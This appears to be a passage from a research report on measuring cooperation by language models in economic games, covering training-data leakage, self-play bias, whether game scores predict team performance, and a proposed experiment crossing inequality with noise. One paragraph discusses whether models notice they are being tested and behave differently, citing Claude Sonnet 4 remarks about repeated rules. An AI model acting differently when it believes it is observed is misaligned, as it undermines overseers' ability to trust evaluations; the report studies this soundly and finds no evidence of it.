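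**Recognition of a famous game.** A model's training data may include the usual result of an experiment. *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025) raises this objection to experiments in which groups of models appear to develop shared conventions. Researchers often change a game's labels as a precaution. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, calls the actions blue and yellow and leaves prisoners out of the game's description. But a model could still recognise the Prisoner's Dilemma from its payoffs.

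A stronger test changes the payoffs so that the familiar answer becomes wrong. In Bin Tareaf's ultimatum variant, a selfish responder should reject anything below 40. Of the twelve models, only a version of DeepSeek-R1 did so reliably. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37. Its cut-off was close to the offers that people typically refuse in the ordinary game, which suggests that it recalled a familiar answer rather than calculating one.

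There is little evidence on whether models play these games differently when they believe they are being tested. In Long and Teplica's first experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes remarked that "the human" had repeated the rules, and once counted a "SEVENTH reminder". These remarks appeared in a tiny fraction of rounds, and only when the prompt named the opponent as Claude. They suggest that the model sometimes noticed an experimenter, but not that this changed its contributions. A limited search found no public goods or bargaining experiment that varied whether a model believed it was in a test.

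Many experiments pair a model with itself, which can hide disagreements that appear when different models play each other. *Representational Similarity* tested all 276 pairings of 23 open-weight models, including each model with itself. The researchers scored each pair's similarity from 0 to 1 by comparing the two models' internal activations on the same texts. In the public goods game, predicted assets were about 27 per cent higher for the most similar pair than for the least similar one, a figure calculated for this report from the published slope. Similar pairs also earned more when dividing a dollar.

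The link held after the researchers controlled for differences in general ability, model size and family, and for how far apart the two players' choices were. It is still a correlation, and unmeasured features of training could explain it. Even so, it is a reason to expect that a score from games between copies of a model will overstate how well that model cooperates with unfamiliar ones.

### Do scores predict behaviour elsewhere?

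A model's score in one cooperation game often fails to predict its behaviour even in another cooperation game, which should be the easiest prediction to make. In Bin Tareaf's experiments, Qwen3-4B never cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma but contributed everything in the public goods game. Qwen3-32B cooperated 95 per cent of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma but contributed only 15 per cent in the first round of the public goods game. Across the eleven models with results for both games, the correlation is about −0.36, or 0.08 without Qwen3-4B. Both correlations are new calculations. The models are small and there are only eleven of them, but the results show no sign of a common tendency to cooperate.

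Scores don't carry over reliably to later versions of a model either, as the fall that Affonso found among OpenAI's small models shows.

In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) tested whether models' behaviour in games predicts their performance on other tasks. They had 41 open-weight models play six games, then put each model in teams that analysed synthetic scientific data and wrote a report. Four teams of two or three agents worked in sequence and shared one budget. Another language model graded the reports for accuracy, quality and completeness, each from 0 to 1.

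The table gives the predicted change in each grade when a model's behaviour in one game is one standard deviation higher and everything else in the regression stays the same. It leaves out the sixth game, whose coefficients are small.

| Behaviour in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| More effort, when the lowest effort counts | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| More contributed to the group's pot | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |
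| More taken from a shared resource | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 (unclear) |
| Same, when players can punish | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
| More withdrawn for team production | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |

Kumar and colleagues say that cooperative profiles "robustly predict" performance, but make clear that they have shown an association, not a cause. Models that contributed more in the public goods game wrote reports that were less accurate and less complete but of higher quality, so the results don't support a simple rule that more cooperative models make better teammates.

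Only the last behaviour in the table predicts worse results on all three grades, and it is hard to interpret as either cooperation or selfishness. In the game it comes from, ten workers in two teams each withdraw up to 10 units from a common pool to improve their own work. Each unit they withdraw reduces their payoff by 1, and each team's output depends on the product of its members' quality. If everyone withdraws 5, both teams fail and each worker loses 5. If everyone withdraws 6, both teams succeed and each worker gains 14. If everyone withdraws 10, both teams still succeed, but each worker gains only 10. Workers need to withdraw enough for their teams to succeed, but withdrawing more than that is wasteful, so the average withdrawal can't be used as a cooperation score.

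The regression's two measures of taking from a shared resource capture nearly the same behaviour, yet their coefficients for quality are large and opposite in sign. This often happens when two predictors are too closely correlated for a regression to separate their effects reliably. The 3,473 observations come from only 41 models, each with one set of game scores. As published, the equation has no term for other differences between models, so it treats repeated results from one model as independent evidence and probably makes the estimates look too precise.

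An experiment within the study is more informative, because it changes the behaviour of the same models. Prompting agents to think about the others' perspective moved play slightly closer to the best outcome for the group. In the science teams, similar prompts made reports a little more complete but had no clear effect on their accuracy or quality. The improvement in the games was small, so a small effect on accuracy or quality could have gone unnoticed.

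The science task may also be a poor test of free-riding, because the agents worked on one project and their prompts gave them no private payoff to protect. Yadav and colleagues also removed private costs, and several models still failed to help each other. General ability didn't predict success in their study. o3 reached 17 per cent of perfect play and the weaker o3-mini reached 50 per cent, although eight models are too few to rule out a relationship.

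### Simple games or richer ones

Simple games have exact benchmarks, and an experimenter can change one number at a time. They also run quickly. All six games in the study by Kumar and colleagues took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for one run of the science task. In a richer environment, a poor result has many possible causes. Qian and colleagues tried Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini in their trading game, but neither could reliably propose a valid trade, so their results would have shown little about how they bargain.

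The case for richer environments is that the failures that matter often can't occur in a simple game. A player that only chooses a number of coins can't forget to pass on a file or use up a shared budget. Players are also more likely to give the textbook answer when the game is a textbook one.

Some designs keep part of both advantages. Qian and colleagues can calculate the largest possible gain from trade in their game, and because they invented it, models are unlikely to have seen it in training. Yadav and colleagues ran a program in their environment that always asks, shares and submits. It completed 204 tasks, which gave them a ceiling for the models. Simple games are still better for finding out why behaviour changes, but the evidence so far doesn't justify skipping tests in a richer environment to find out whether the change matters to a working team.

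### A test that crosses inequality with noise

The following design uses the two-player public goods game. Players may contribute any whole number of coins, and each round has a 0.8 probability of being followed by another. There are three versions:

| Version | Endowments X / Y | Multipliers X / Y | Discount factor X needs for full contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 4 / 4 | 1.5 / 1.5 | 0.33 |
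| Unequal endowments | 6 / 2 | 1.5 / 1.5 | never worthwhile |
| Aligned (richer player more productive) | 6 / 2 | 1.8 / 1.2 | 0.50 |

The last two versions have the same endowments, but only the aligned one can sustain full contribution. With equal multipliers, X has no reason to contribute more than 4 of its 6 coins if contributions stay constant. Comparing the two versions separates a response to inequality from a response to temptation. For Q-learners that learn win-stay, lose-shift, endowments of 5 and 3 produce the same pattern.

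Each version runs under three conditions:

- Returns are fixed, and players see each other's contributions.
- Returns are random, and players see each other's contributions. After both have chosen, the software multiplies the pot by a further random number between 0.25 and 1.75, which averages 1.
- Returns are random in the same way, but each player sees only its own payoff.

If a player cares only about its average payoff, random returns should matter to it only when contributions are hidden, because bad luck can then look like free-riding. In the equal version, for example, a player who contributes everything gets 3 coins either when its partner does the same and the random number is 0.5, or when its partner free-rides and the number is 1.

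| Hypothesis | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Inequality itself lowers contributions | Aligned pairs contribute as large a share as equal pairs |
| Temptation lowers contributions | X contributes as large a share with unequal endowments as in the aligned version |
| Noise itself lowers contributions | With contributions visible, random returns make no difference |
| Noise lowers contributions by hiding free-riding | Hiding contributions makes no difference when returns are random |
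| Inequality makes noise more harmful | Hidden, random returns lower contributions no more in the aligned version than in the equal one |

The last hypothesis has a basis in the payoffs. Under a grim trigger, a player in the equal version gains nothing overall by free-riding once if the partner has at least a one in eight chance of noticing. In the aligned version, X is deterred only if that chance is at least one in four.

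Every model should play both X and Y. Its partners should include a copy of itself, models from other developers, and three simple programs: one that always contributes, one that never does, and one that matches the proportion its partner last gave. Evaluators can calculate the exact best response to each program. A model that keeps giving everything to a partner that never contributes isn't reciprocating.

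Several controls deal with these threats. Single-round games at f = 0.5 and f = 2.5 check understanding, because the player's best choice is then also best for the group. Another check fixes returns but hides contributions, so players can work out what their partner gave from their own payoff. The prompts never name the game, and they vary the order of the options and the stated goal (none, own payoff or group total). They also use neutral, moral and risk-based descriptions, as *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) does for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Half of the prompts describe the game as a test.

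The main measure is the share of its endowment that each player contributes over a match. The experimenters should separately report first-round contributions, the pair's total payoff and its division between the players. They should also decide in advance which differences are too small to matter, since failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none. If contributions vary between matches with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, and inequality doesn't change the effect of noise, about 310 matches for each combination of inequality and noise would give an 80 per cent chance of confirming that any such change is smaller than 10 points.

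A bargaining version would replace the public goods game with a choice between two deals, worth either (3, 2) and (2, 3) or (4, 1) and (2, 2), and add random error to what each player knows about its own payoffs. If models from different developers agreed as often with the second pair of deals as with the first, that would count against the idea that asymmetry causes normative disagreement.

To test whether game scores predict how many requests a model answers, the same models would then work in an environment like that of Yadav and colleagues, with the number of requests held constant. The hypothesis is that models that contribute more at f = 1.5 also answer more requests. It fails if adding game scores to a measure of general ability doesn't improve predictions for models left out of the analysis.
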